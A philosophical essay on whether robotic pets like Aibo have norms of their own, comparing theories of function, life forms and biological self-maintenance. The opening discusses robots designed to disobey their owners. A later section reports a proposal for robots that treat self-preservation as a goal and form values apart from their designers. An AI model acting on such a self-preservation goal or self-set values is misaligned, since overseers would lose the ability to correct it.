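In September 2000 Kaplan presented *Free creatures*, a workshop paper on the role of uselessness in the design of artificial pets. He proposed that designers make these pets free creatures rather than try to make them useful. Donath, who cites the paper, contrasts this with the traditional aim of robotics, which is to build intelligent tools that serve their owners. An artificial pet need not accept commands, and it makes demands of its own. People start to credit a machine with a will, rather than thinking of it as simply a machine, when it doesn't do exactly what they ask.

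Kaplan made a similar case in 2004. He argued that robots must offer a new kind of experience to find a place in the home, but do not have to be useful. He thought a robot could hold people's interest for years if it kept developing. The more its owner played with it, the more its behaviour would change, giving the owner new reasons to play. In 2005 New Scientist's *Robo-pups created with curiosity in mind* reported on Aibos at the Paris laboratory that had a form of artificial curiosity. One part of the software controlled simple behaviour and predicted its effects, such as how a ball would roll after a kick, and another part analysed how accurate these predictions were. The robots slowly learned to explore their surroundings, then played with toys and tried to communicate with other Aibos.

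An artificial pet that is useless by design can still have a function, and so it can still fail. Tripaldi, in *In Praise Of Useless Robots*, describes machines that come close to having no function. In 2021 the artist Anicka Yi filled a hall at Tate Modern in London with floating "aerobes", which changed height and behaviour as visitors approached. Tripaldi says that they serve no instrumental function, but she also calls such robots instruments of aesthetic contemplation, and an aerobe that sank to the floor on the first morning would have been a failure. Kaplan's pets are useless in a similarly limited sense. They have no errands to run, but they are supposed to be interesting company, and sometimes refusing makes them more interesting.

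### Whose norm is disobedience?

Suppose Sony's specification calls for some disobedience, so that an Aibo that works properly ignores one call in five (an invented figure). If each call is independent, the chance of it obeying a hundred calls in a row is about one in five billion, so an Aibo that always came would almost certainly be defective. An Aibo that works properly meets a norm when it ignores a call, and that norm could be Sony's or its own.

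The norm behind Aibo's refusals is arguably Sony's, because Sony's engineers put the refusals into the software and could remove them with an update. After that, an ignored call would be a fault. The owner can't get rid of the refusals by disliking them, but this shows only that the norm isn't hers. A cash machine also refuses a withdrawal when the user's account is empty, under a norm set by the bank.

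The best case for treating the refusal as the robot's own begins with the fact that the engineers wrote no rule about this particular call. The refusal came from the state of the battery and from months of petting and scolding that nobody at Sony could have predicted. A curious Aibo might even ignore its owner because it was learning to kick a ball. The designers wanted some disobedience, but that does not settle whether the refusal is Aibo's own. Parents who raise a daughter to think for herself want her to disagree with them sometimes, and her opinions are still hers.

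The comparison with the daughter supports the view that the refusal is the robot's own act, in the sense that it comes from the robot's internal state rather than from remote control. It gives much less support to the view that the norm is the robot's own. The daughter can examine the principles her parents taught her and decide to live by others. Aibo can come to prefer one toy to another, but it cannot evaluate whether it ought to be curious or disobedient.

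Unpredictability doesn't give an artefact norms of its own. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that every artefact goes beyond what its maker intended and is to that extent wild. A car that rusts in a way its makers did not foresee is wild in this sense, but it isn't following a norm of its own.

Millikan's theory explains how a norm can apply to a single refusal and still come from elsewhere. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before. That shade has no history of selection, but its function is to hide the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the surroundings. Millikan calls this a derived function. Aibo's refusal can likewise have the function of getting its battery charged, even though no engineer foresaw that refusal. It gets this function from the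 software that balances the robot's drives, and the software got its function from Sony, just as the chameleon's mechanism got its function from natural selection. The norm is therefore better attributed to Sony, even though the refusal is Aibo's own.

### Does the norm lapse when nobody wants it?

According to premise 3 of the argument against Aibo, norms that come from someone's purposes lapse or change when those purposes do. Suppose an Aibo from 1999 has a snapped leg. Its designers have moved on to other work, and its present owner bought it as an ornament and likes it lying down, so nobody wants it to walk. If premise 3 were true, its leg would no longer be broken. That is hard to believe, since a museum curator who wrote "left foreleg broken" on the label would be right.

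Theories that place an artefact's function in its past can explain why. Sony's engineers intended the leg to carry the robot, and what people want today cannot change what the engineers intended in 1999. It cannot change a history of copying either. The philosopher Crawford Elder thinks the history that shapes an artefact is largely or even entirely independent of its maker's will. Such a history also determines what sort of thing an object is. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* explains that Millikan and those who agree with her classify things by their proper functions, not by what they can do. By that standard, the robot on the shelf is still an Aibo, though a defective one.

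Houkes and Vermaas provide the best defence of premise 3. They argue that production alone can't decide what an artefact is for, because it would do so "once and for everyone", whereas artefacts can change their purpose. Plate armour, for instance, has new uses that have replaced its original one, and it would be odd to fault a suit of armour in a hallway because it could no longer stop a lance. Likewise, if everyone forgot the plan for keeping an Aibo as a pet, a snapped leg might no longer be a fault.

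But a use plan doesn't disappear when one owner loses interest or one company changes its strategy. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* recounts that after Sony ended support for the early models in 2014, private businesses began to repair them with spare parts from robots beyond repair. The plan for keeping an Aibo as a pet continued without Sony's support. A function also doesn't change just because its designers change their minds. If Sony's engineers privately come to prefer a dog that tires of its ball, the robots already in people's homes keep their function until the engineers send out new software or tell owners to expect something different. Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands, because it fits an owner's whim but not a function that other people still rely on or that a past design has fixed.

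This undermines the original four-step argument. The norm that an Aibo's leg should carry it passes the test in the revised premise 1, because the norm would still apply if neither Sony nor the owner wanted it to. But passing that test is not enough to make the norm Aibo's own.

There is also a reason to think that the norm is still borrowed. A dead man's will binds his heirs, and he can no longer change it, but it still carries out his wishes and not those of the furniture he left them. Similarly, Sony's purposes in 1999 still determine what the leg is for, although Sony cannot now go back and change them. If the company had made Aibo as a statue that lay on a shelf, a leg that could not bear weight would never have been a defect. The norm is independent of what the makers want now, but not of what they wanted then. The argument can take account of this without premise 3:

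1. A norm is a thing's own only if it does not rest wholly on purposes that its makers or owners have or once had.
2. Every norm by which an Aibo can fail rests wholly on such purposes.
3. So an Aibo has no norms of its own.

The new first premise also fits the cases that were a problem for the old one. The bishop's diagonal move depends on what chess players have wanted, so it is borrowed. The girl's duty to be home by six depends partly on her own promise, so it can be hers even though her mother may release her from it.

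Preston would probably resist the second premise. She thinks that neither purposes nor functions come first, because both arise in the same social process. Sony's engineers took the idea of a pet that fetches and offers a paw from a long practice of keeping dogs. This is a fair objection to anyone who traces Aibo's norms to a few people at Sony in the 1990s. It is weaker support for the claim that the norms belong to Aibo, because that practice also grew out of what people wanted from their animals. If Preston is right, Aibo's norms come from the many people who shaped that practice.

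## Norms that come from descent and species

People shaped living dogs to suit their wants too, but a dog can fail in ways that don't depend on anyone's wishes. Suppose a dog breaks a hind leg and the bone sets badly. The leg is defective even if the dog's owner is pleased that she no longer has to chase it across the park. Unlike Aibo's norms, the norm that a dog's leg should carry it doesn't seem to rest on the purposes of any maker or owner. Philosophers explain such norms either by the animal's ancestry or by the kind of animal it is.

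### Functions as selected effects

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part has a function when it is there because of what it does. Dogs have legs because legs carry dogs around. This sounds circular, since an effect seems to explain its own cause. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, shows how natural selection resolves the puzzle. His example is the zebra's stripes, which according to the leading theory deter biting flies. Stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is part of why zebras have stripes now. The effect that explains today's stripes came earlier, and nobody had to intend it.

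In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander identifies a trait's proper function with the effect that natural selection selected it for. In the fuller version that Buller quotes, an organ should do what organs of its type did to help the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and what caused selection to favour the genotype that produces the organ. A dog's legs should carry the dog because legs carried its ancestors to food and mates.

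Neander's formula refers to genotypes, so it doesn't apply to machines. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a broader definition, intended to cover organs, words, customs and screwdrivers. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and it exists partly because they did it. An item can also derive a function from the device that produced it, as a chameleon's new shade of brown does.

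On either version, a trait's history determines what it is supposed to do, and its present condition determines whether it can do it. The owner's pleasure changes neither the lame leg's history nor its condition. Paul Sheldon Davies objects that historical accounts leave no room for malfunction. He argues that selection favoured legs that could carry an animal, so a leg that cannot do so isn't one of the favoured type and has no function to fail at. One reply, in keeping with Millikan's way of classifying things, is that a leg belongs to its type by descent, not performance. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, also sides with the historical accounts but thinks they need some adjustment to meet Davies's objection.

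Human preference can still change a dog's functions, but only slowly, through breeding, so one owner's fondness for a lame dog doesn't change what its legs are for. According to Garson, a trait's function is usually what selection favoured it for recently. If breeders spent several thousand years choosing dogs that couldn't walk and carrying them everywhere, the legs would eventually lose the function of walking, as the eyes of blind cave fish have lost the function of seeing.

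### Life forms

The other account comes from Michael Thompson, a different philosopher from the David L. Thompson who wrote *Norms of Life*. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), Michael Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who visits a distant reef. She finds a tiny specimen with short tentacles and a very thin bell, and takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species, the cross jelly, perhaps damaged by pollution. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, as is another reef many miles away. She concludes that she has discovered a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly, and that her first specimen, judged by the standard of its own species rather than the cross jelly's, was healthy apart from a few broken tentacles.

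Michael Thompson calls sentences such as "the dog hunts by scent" natural-historical judgements. Another example is "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles", which an expert writes in her monograph. These sentences describe a life form, the kind to which an animal belongs, rather than report statistics. The average jelly has probably lost some tentacles. The expert also writes that the egg develops into a polyp and then an adult, although nearly all eggs die first. If even a sizeable share had become adults, the seas would soon have filled with jelly. Likewise, the sentence about dogs is not refuted by a dog that cannot smell, and that dog is defective by the description of its life form.

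The British philosopher Philippa Foot developed this idea in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). In a passage quoted in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, she calls the goodness of living things "autonomous" because it depends directly on how an individual relates to the life form of its species. A fast deer may run into a trap that a slow one never reaches, but Levy (2009) explains that Foot would still count the slow deer as defective, because speed matters in the life of deer generally.

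Foot does not think that every truth about a species sets a standard for its members. Levy describes Foot's contrast between the round blue patch on a blue tit's head, which Foot believes plays no part in its survival or reproduction, and the peacock's tail, which attracts females. A tit without the patch is only unusual, while a peacock without a bright tail is defective. This contrast relies on the idea of function, and Land (2019) notes that it is not immediately clear how Foot understands functions. Millum (2006) argues that Millikan's theory explains talk of functions better than the life-form account does, and that we should follow the evolutionary theory where the two conflict. Both lead to the same conclusion about the lame dog, so harder cases are needed to tell them apart.

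### Flat faces, a chance dog and a mule

Pugs and bulldogs have short skulls because breeders liked the look, and many struggle to breathe. In *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, Parviainen and Turja (2021) call breeding animals or shaping objects to appeal to people's need to care for something "Bambification". A pug's face and an Aibo's face are both examples.

On the selected-effects account, the pug's face has the function of pleasing people and its airway has the function of carrying air. Garson accepts that functions can conflict in this way. The airway keeps its function under breeding because a puppy that gets no air dies before it can reproduce, so natural selection continues. A pug that gasps on the stairs fails by a norm its breeders did not set, while one with a long muzzle fails only by the breeders' standard. A living dog can therefore have norms of its own as well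 as norms borrowed from its breeders.

The life-form account leads to the same verdict only if we measure the animal against the right kind. Michael Thompson remarks that a dog might be badly deformed as a dog and still win prizes among St Bernards, so he evidently judges it as a dog and not as a St Bernard. But a breeder could reply that we are repeating the jellyfish expert's mistake, and that noisy breathing is normal for a pug. One could answer that a pug needs air to run and pants to cool itself, so a blocked airway interferes with much else that pugs do. That is a good reason to pity the breed, but it is harder to use within the life-form account, where we measure individuals by their kind and have no obvious way to call a whole kind defective. The selected-effects account handles this case better because it depends on the airway's history, however we classify breeds.

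The chance duplicate is a harder case for the selected-effects account. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and by coincidence turning it into an exact physical replica of him, now known as Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar double and accepts that its heart does not have the function of circulating blood, and that its scratching of an itch has no function, because neither has the right history. If the lightning copied our lame dog instead, then on Millikan's theory the copy's leg would not be malfunctioning, although a vet could find no difference between the two animals.

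Millikan defends this by saying that she is describing what functions are, not how people use the word. People who speak good English can still mistake fool's gold for gold. Nothing nearly as complex as an animal has ever existed without a history of selection, which is why the example is not a problem for biologists. But the chance dog cannot reach its food bowl, and something seems to be wrong with it whatever we say about its leg. If it had puppies, their legs would be copies of legs that had helped a parent survive, so they could have functions that the parent's legs lacked.

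A defender of life forms can call the chance dog a dog if we can tell an animal's life form from how it lives. The jellyfish expert identified her new species by observation, without tracing its ancestry. But if belonging to a life form also requires descent, there is no form to judge the chance dog by, and the account has the same problem as Millikan's.

An Aibo's leg easily meets Millikan's definition of having a proper function, because Sony copied it from earlier legs that worked. Her theory therefore gives the robot's leg a function but denies one to the leg of an animal without such a history, even though that animal can starve. This suggests that a proper function is not enough to give something a norm of its own.

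A mule, the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse, is almost always sterile. On the selected-effects account, a female mule's ovaries are defective because they descend from ovaries that produced fertile eggs. On the life-form account, the answer depends on which kind the mule belongs to. If mules are a kind of their own, sterility is part of their natural history, and a fertile mule is abnormal. But Michael Thompson says an expert can look at other jellies of the same kind to identify the reproductive organs of one that never reproduces. With a mule, she would have to look at horses and donkeys instead.

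A creature can have norms of its own even if it cannot reproduce. A mule is sterile, but its broken leg is as defective as a horse's, so Aibo's inability to reproduce does not by itself show that it lacks such norms. The selected-effects account requires a creature to have ancestors of the right sort, but not descendants.

### Does a product line undergo selection?

Some traits of Aibo's predecessors have lasted longer than others. If Sony kept the wagging tail from one model to the next because buyers loved it, the tail would have a proper function on Millikan's definition, just like the behaviour that owners liked after an overnight update. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes a precedent for counting such choices as selection. Goblot, a French philosopher writing at the start of the twentieth century, held that functions are selected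 effects and that selection includes intelligent design as well as natural selection.

Garson's own theory also requires selection to take place in a population, which he defines as individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using common resources. He adds this condition to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Two hungry mice that run for the same food pellet meet the condition. Robotic pets might meet it too, since a household with money and space for only one robot will not buy an Aibo if it has already bought a Lovot.

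Sony's line may not have undergone much selection. It has had only a handful of models, and its engineers could plan changes instead of waiting for useful accidents. They could add a sleep instinct that no earlier Aibo had, or bring back a feature they had dropped. When Sony ended production in 2006, every trait disappeared at once, whether or not buyers liked it. But these are differences of degree. Dog breeders plan too, although they can only choose among the puppies that are born.

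Even if the product line does undergo selection, that selection may not give Aibo norms of its own. Sony would have kept the tail because it pleased buyers, so the tail's function would be to please buyers, and its norm might be borrowed from them. A defender of robots can reply that flowers evolved their colours by attracting bees, and nobody concludes that the norm for a flower's colour belongs to the bees. Peahens' tastes likewise shaped the peacock's tail. It is not obvious why a norm should count as borrowed just because the tastes that shaped it are human.

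This is a good objection, and it shows that selection by somebody else's taste does not automatically make a norm borrowed. But a flower also has to survive frost and drought and make its own seeds, so the bee's preference is only one of many conditions that affect whether there will be more flowers of that kind. Sony decides whether there will be more Aibos, and it makes them to suit people. It keeps even the robot's ability to get up after a fall because owners would complain without it. The pug is an intermediate case, since its muzzle exists to please people but its airway does not, and Aibo has nothing that corresponds to the airway.

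Garson's theory may also apply to learning within a single robot. He thinks trial and error can create new functions without copying, as when a baby learns that a piercing cry attracts its father better than a softer one. If an owner absent-mindedly strokes her Aibo whenever it whimpers, the robot will whimper more and do other things less. On Garson's theory, the whimpering may then acquire the function of getting the robot stroked, though neither Sony nor the owner wanted this. Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, prefers to derive such functions from the mechanism that does the learning. Conley's approach is more convincing for Aibo, and it means that the norm for the whimper belongs to Sony, as does the norm for the robot's refusals.

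### A life form or a product line?

"The ERS-7 docks itself to recharge" looks very much like a natural-historical judgement, because it remains true even if most surviving ERS-7s are lying in cupboards, and an ERS-7 that cannot find its charger is defective. Foot would reject the comparison, since she attributes natural goodness only to living things and their parts, characteristics and operations, but this restriction does not explain why only living things qualify.

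A textbook list of the signs of life does not clearly rule out Aibo. In *The Representation of Life*, Michael Thompson examines one such list, from Helena Curtis's *Biology*. It has seven signs: living things are highly organised, keep their internal state steady, grow and develop, are adapted, take in and transform energy, respond to stimuli and reproduce. On a generous reading, Aibo shows several of these, since it turns electricity into movement, responds to touch and passes through stages from baby to adult. It does not reproduce, but neither do mules, which are living things.

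Michael Thompson thinks that such lists cannot define life. A fresh corpse is still highly organised, for example, and no single scale measures the organisation of both a car and a diamond. In his view, to think of something as alive is to think of it through its life form. Aibo's good score on the list is therefore weak evidence that it has a life form, but anyone who wants to exclude Aibo also needs something better than the list.

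A more useful difference is how people find out what the standard is. When the jellyfish expert found a reef full of short-tentacled jellies, she changed her mind about what was normal. If a technician found a warehouse full of limping Aibos, he would consult Sony's design and suspect a bad batch of motors, rather than conclude that limping was normal for an Aibo.

The facts about a living thing also explain one another. A dog hunts by scent to find food, which lets it grow and raise puppies that hunt by scent in their turn. Explaining why Aibo chases a ball soon involves the people who enjoy watching it, so Aibo is better described as a product line than as a species. Shepherds' needs also explain why a sheepdog herds sheep, but herding is only part of the dog's life, and the explanation of its lungs and stomach would be the same if there were no shepherds.

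Parviainen and Turja also argue against calling robots "companion species", a term that the American scholar Donna Haraway uses for animals and other beings that live closely with people. They argue that people design robots and determine how they interact, whereas pets have initiatives and lives of their own. This contrast has to allow for breeding, through which people have also designed parts of some pets, such as the pug. Parviainen and Turja add that robots do not undergo Darwinian evolution, and they worry that the word "species" encourages unrealistic expectations of machines.

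### What living dogs made of Aibo

One might expect a dog to recognize another dog. In *Social behaviour of dogs encountering AIBO, an animal-like robot*, Kubinyi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004) tested 24 adult pet dogs and 16 aged four to five months. The dogs encountered one of four partners: a remote-controlled car, an Aibo, an Aibo in a furry cover that smelled of puppy, or a real two-month-old puppy. In a neutral situation, the dog could interact freely with its partner for one minute in a closed arena with its owner present. In a feeding situation, the partner arrived while the dog was eating.

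Both adult and young dogs distinguished to some extent between living and non-living partners, but they responded significantly more to the furry Aibo than to the car. Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?* reports that adult dogs approached the puppy and the furry Aibo sooner than the car or the bare robot. When there was no food, the young dogs growled at the puppy and both versions of Aibo, but not at the car. When there was meat, dogs growled a little at the furry robot and much more at the puppy. In one trial, a Belgian shepherd growled at an approaching Aibo. When the robot kept walking, the dog jumped over the plate and attacked the robot.

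Discover concludes that the dogs saw Aibo as another dog but soon worked out that it was not. They would make a play gesture, wait a moment and give up when the robot failed to respond. The researchers write more cautiously, in a passage quoted by Nova (2007) in *A dog reaction to an AIBO, an AIBO with fur*, that Aibo was not a "real" social partner for the dogs in all respects. They also wonder whether puppies that had only ever known the robot would accept it as one.

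Japan Forward's *Sony Experiment* describes a later test that Sony ran itself with the zoologist Tadaaki Imaizumi. Nine of 13 dogs approached Aibo and sniffed it, six of them at the rear. Three dogs then lived with a robot for three weeks, and on the eighth day a young toy poodle rolled over and showed it his stomach. Sony reported that in many cases the dogs recognised Aibo as a living creature. That is a lot to conclude from so few animals, especially as the account mentions no comparison with a toy or another machine.

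This comparison matters because dogs react socially to things that look nothing like dogs. In *Companion dogs show signs of jealous behaviour toward non-living agents*, researchers hid a remote-controlled car under a white plastic cover. In one condition, an experimenter gave the car commands, then petted and praised it. If dogs can show signs of jealousy towards a covered toy car, a dog showing its stomach to Aibo is weak evidence of what Aibo is.

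Even a perfect imitation of a dog would not settle whether Aibo is one. Discover also describes a robot that a biologist covered with the skin of a female bowerbird. Male bowerbirds courted it, but that did not make it a bowerbird. Their courtship counts as a mistake only if something other than their reaction determines what a bowerbird is. On the selected-effects account, a dog's ability to recognise other dogs has its own function and can misfire. The experiments can show which shapes, smells and movements trigger it, but not that Aibo has a dog's ancestry or life form.

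### Robots that copy themselves

No robotic pet on sale builds its own successors. Suppose some did, using spare parts from a common store, and the copies had small errors. One robot in a hundred returns to its charger a little early, and robots of this type leave 11 copies for every 10 that the others leave. After 49 generations, more than half of the robots would charge early, even if no person had noticed the habit. Competition for parts would also make the robots a population by Garson's definition.

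However, copying and unequal success may not be enough to give something a function. Garson discusses a machine, invented by the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they come to outnumber rough ones, but Schaffner doubts that their smoothness has a function. Garson hopes to exclude such cases by requiring that the things copied form a population. But if a bearing in a gap keeps another one out, the bearings seem to compete for a common resource, and his definition would include them.

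The robots have a better claim to norms of their own than the bearings do, because charging early helps each robot keep working and build copies, whereas the bearings contribute nothing to their own duplication. If a robot's charging routine broke down, the robot would fail by a norm that none of its makers or owners had chosen. The engineers who built the first generation would not have set that norm merely by starting the process, just as a breeder who releases a pair of dogs on an island does not decide what their descendants' legs will be for. On the selected-effects account, robots with such a history could have norms of their own, so being made of plastic and metal is not what prevents Aibo from having them.

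Followers of Foot could still deny that the robots are alive, and might ask whether being alive also requires something like metabolism. Another objection does not depend on any definition of life. Selection favours whatever produces more copies, which need not be good for the individual. If robots that took themselves apart to supply components left more copies, self-dismantling could become one of their functions, and a robot that stayed intact would then be malfunctioning even though it would last longer.

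## Norms that come from self-maintenance

On another theory, a system has norms of its own when it must keep acting in order to go on existing, and it fails when its activity no longer keeps it going. The norm comes from how the system works now, not from its ancestry. A robot that stays intact could be malfunctioning if judged only by its ancestry, but not on this theory. Something really is wrong with the chance dog, however, because it will starve if it cannot reach its food bowl.

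### From metabolism to adaptivity

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this idea in the 1960s. Unlike a stone, which lasts as long as nothing breaks it, an animal constantly loses and replaces the material in its body. Only its organisation persists, and it has to find food and air to keep the process going. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, quote Jonas's remark that "to be" is an organism's "intrinsic goal".

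The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela used the word "autonomy" for this kind of organisation. Engineers usually call a robot autonomous if it works without remote control, as Aibo does, but Varela's sense is much stricter. Battle explains in *Principles of robot autonomy* that, for Varela, autonomy requires organisational closure, a circular arrangement through which a system maintains its own identity. In a living cell, for example, the membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions produce the membrane.

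In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added the idea of adaptivity to explain how a system can do better or worse while it is still alive. Closure alone does not account for this. A self-maintaining system can go on existing only within a certain range of internal conditions, called its viability. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether its state is moving towards the edge of that range or away from it, and it can reverse movement towards the edge. For example, a dog starts panting on a hot day well before it is in danger of heatstroke.

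### Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell

Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to show exactly what it means for a system to follow norms that it has produced itself. They begin with a graph from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, with an animal's food reserves on one axis and its water on the other. The animal lives as long as its state stays inside a certain area of the graph and dies if it leaves, so the basic norm is to stay inside.

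They find two problems with the usual versions of this picture. If crossing the boundary means death, an animal either meets the norm or dies, which leaves out animals that get into trouble and recover. Modellers also tend either to draw the boundary themselves and study how behaviour keeps a system inside it, or to derive the boundary from a model of metabolism and leave out behaviour. In the first kind of model, the norm comes from the modeller, much as Aibo's norms come from Sony.

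Their solution is a computer model of a protocell, a very simple imaginary cell. It contains a substance A, which stands for the cell's whole metabolism, and it takes in food, F. Two units of A react with one of food to make three of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily breaks down into waste. With their constants put in, the amount of A changes as follows:

dA/dt = 0.5·F·A² − 0.075·A³ − A

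The first term is growth, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is breakdown. Because growth depends on the square of A, a cell with little A cannot replace what it loses. When the food level is fixed at 1.4, a cell that starts with A above about 1.76 settles at 7.57 (alive), while one that starts below that level falls to zero (dead). If the food level stays below about 1.09, there is no stable living state, and every cell eventually dies.

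Barandiaran and Egbert use this to divide living cells into three groups. A cell is viable if it will stay alive at the present food level, precarious if it will die unless the food level rises, and terminal if the food level can't rise quickly enough to save it, for instance because the membrane lets in only so much food at a time. Only the precarious cells can fail reversibly. Each needs some smallest steady increase in food to become viable again before it becomes terminal. A cell with plenty of A needs a small increase, and one that has almost run out needs a large one. Barandiaran and Egbert call the pattern of required increases the normative field, and they use it to measure how badly a cell is doing as well as whether it is alive.

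So far the cell cannot affect its food supply. Barandiaran and Egbert next let it swim across a surface where food is most concentrated at one point. It moves somewhat like the bacterium *E. coli*, going straight ahead while the food level rises and turning in a random direction when the level falls. Its sensing includes a small random error, so it sometimes misjudges the change. They call the cell's behaviour norm-following when the effect of that behaviour correlates positively with the normative field, roughly meaning that the movement changes the food supply in the direction the cell needs.

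They show typical paths for three cells that start at different distances from the food. One moves slightly the wrong way at first, then heads towards the food, but too late to survive. A second starts out precarious, approaches the food, strays from it and then becomes viable. It leaves the viable region once more before returning for good. The third also survives. The second cell is the most useful example because it survives despite making mistakes.

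In another version, the cell always swims directly towards the food. Some cells that would have died at a fixed food level now survive, because they reach better conditions in time. Others start too far away or with too little A, and die even though they always move in the right direction.

The simulations illustrate what the terms mean, but the protocell is far too simple to be evidence about real organisms. Barandiaran and Egbert note that its swimming responds only to the food outside, not to the amount of A inside. More food is always good for this cell, so it can follow its norm without responding to its own condition. They suggest that full agency may require a system's internal condition to affect what it does. Aibo is ahead of the protocell in this respect, since its behaviour depends on its battery level.

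### A worked example

A simpler equation, which is an illustration and not Barandiaran and Egbert's own, makes it easier to see where the limit comes from:

dx/dt = f·x²/(1 + x²) − x

Here x is the amount of living material and f is the supply of food. The first term is growth and the second is decay. When f is 2.5, growth and decay balance at x = 2, which is the living state. If x rises to 3, growth is only 2.25 while decay is 3, so x falls back. If x drops to 1, growth is 1.25 while decay is 1, so x recovers. Growth and decay are also equal at x = 0.5, but below that level the system shrinks until nothing is left. At x = 0.4, for example, growth is about 0.34 and decay is 0.4.

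Now suppose the supply falls to 1.5. Decay then exceeds growth at every level of x above zero, so the system starts to die. The fall in x from 2 to 0.5 takes about 4.7 units of time. If the supply returns to 2.5 after 4 units, x has reached about 0.63 and climbs back to 2. If the supply returns after 5 units, x is about 0.43 and keeps falling, even though the supply is back at its original level.

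The point of no return, 0.5, follows from the way growth and decay depend on x, although the number does not appear in the equation. Whether x is too low therefore does not depend on anyone's opinion. An observer who decided that 0.4 was healthy would be wrong, at least if healthy systems are supposed to last. The point of no return can move only if the system or its surroundings change. With a supply of 3, for example, it would be about 0.38, and the system at 0.43 could still recover.

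Whoever chose the equation also indirectly chose the limit. For a real cell, though, the equation would describe chemistry that already existed before the equation was written.

### Aibo's battery

Suppose an ERS-7 looks for its charging station when its battery falls to 20% (an invented figure). The software reads this threshold from memory, and an engineer could change it to 10% or 40%. By contrast, nothing in the protocell stores the number 1.76 or checks A against it. The norm consists in what would happen to the cell under different conditions and what would have to change for it to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert stress that norms are not mechanisms inside a system.

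A stored threshold does not rule out a norm of the robot's own. A dog's hunger also depends on a kind of setting, since the dog becomes hungry long before it starves. That setting is good or bad for the dog because there is a further limit, and a dog whose appetite fails will starve. Aibo also has a limit that Sony cannot simply rewrite, because physics determines when its electronics lose power. If it looks for its charger too late, it will stop on the carpet. But an empty battery does not destroy the robot. The body and the stored memories remain, and an owner who finds it the next day can put it on the charger. A lithium battery left flat for many months may be ruined, but the owner can replace it.

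Aibo's ability to stop and restart doesn't settle the question either, because tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, show no detectable activity for years and revive in water. But an active tardigrade has to keep rebuilding its own body to stay alive. An active Aibo uses electricity to run its motors, not to make or repair them, and the motors wear out with use, so the robot would last longest if it stayed switched off.

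Keeping an internal variable within limits is not enough to give a robot norms of its own. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis, or steady internal conditions, when it returns to its charging station. That description is fair, but a thermostat also keeps a room's temperature steady. The paper then asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. Feeling is a separate question from having norms, since a bacterium can starve whether or not it feels anything.

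### Vulnerable robots

Making robots easier to damage would be one way to bring them closer to living things. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own condition, as organisms do, with self-preservation as a goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they argue that a robot doesn't need to look after itself if people keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable. A robot with a soft body and embedded sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. Man and Damasio hope that such a robot would discover basic goals and values instead of getting them from its designers.

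Their main interest is in feeling and in machines that cope better with unfamiliar surroundings. Softness matters as a source of norms only if damage threatens something that the robot's own activity keeps going. A silicone skin that a technician replaces every spring does not meet this condition, any more than a car tyre does. But if the robot gathered material to mend its skin, and a tear would let dirt into the pumps that deliver this material, the skin and the pumps would depend on each other, as a cell's membrane and its chemistry do.

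Engineers have already built robots that find some of their own energy. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* describes EcoBot-III, which runs on houseflies and partially treated sewage. An earlier machine could catch slugs but could not have got enough energy from them to run on its own. Bacteria inside EcoBot-III digest the food and produce electricity. If the robot stopped feeding for long enough, the bacteria would die, but the frame and pumps could be used with a new colony.

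Other researchers have tried to create vulnerability in software. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites a later paper by Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven, *Need is All You Need*, about a neural network whose image classifications can help or harm its ability to learn. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a simulated agent with three competing needs that must judge which need is most pressing and how to meet it. According to the paper, the agent "moves toward its own oblivion" when it misjudges how to meet its needs, while large language models lack "existential stakes".

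The agent may well have competing needs, as Aibo does, but these aren't enough to support the claim about oblivion. When a variable in a simulation leaves its range, the programmer can have the run end, restart it or let the agent continue with reserves below zero. Barandiaran and Egbert similarly criticize models whose limits are imposed from outside. Their own simulated protocell avoids that problem because its limit emerges from the equation, but it too exists only as numbers that anyone can save and reload.

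A simulated agent is a pattern of computation that ends when the run ends, but a programmer could save it just by changing a line of code, whereas a starving dog needs food. The agent would come closer to having norms of its own if it controlled a robot and its needs tracked what the robot's body required to stay intact.

### Is staying in existence a norm?

Even a body that has to maintain itself may seem to provide only facts. The worked equation shows that x will fall from 0.43 to zero if the supply is 2.5, but it does not obviously follow that anything has gone wrong. Barandiaran and Egbert discuss the general form of this objection, which comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He held that statements about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be.

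They answer it with Kant's idea that a norm can be a condition for something to be possible at all. In their example, linguistic communication would be impossible if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm for communication. In the same way, a living protocell can only exist if its chemistry keeps replacing what breaks down.

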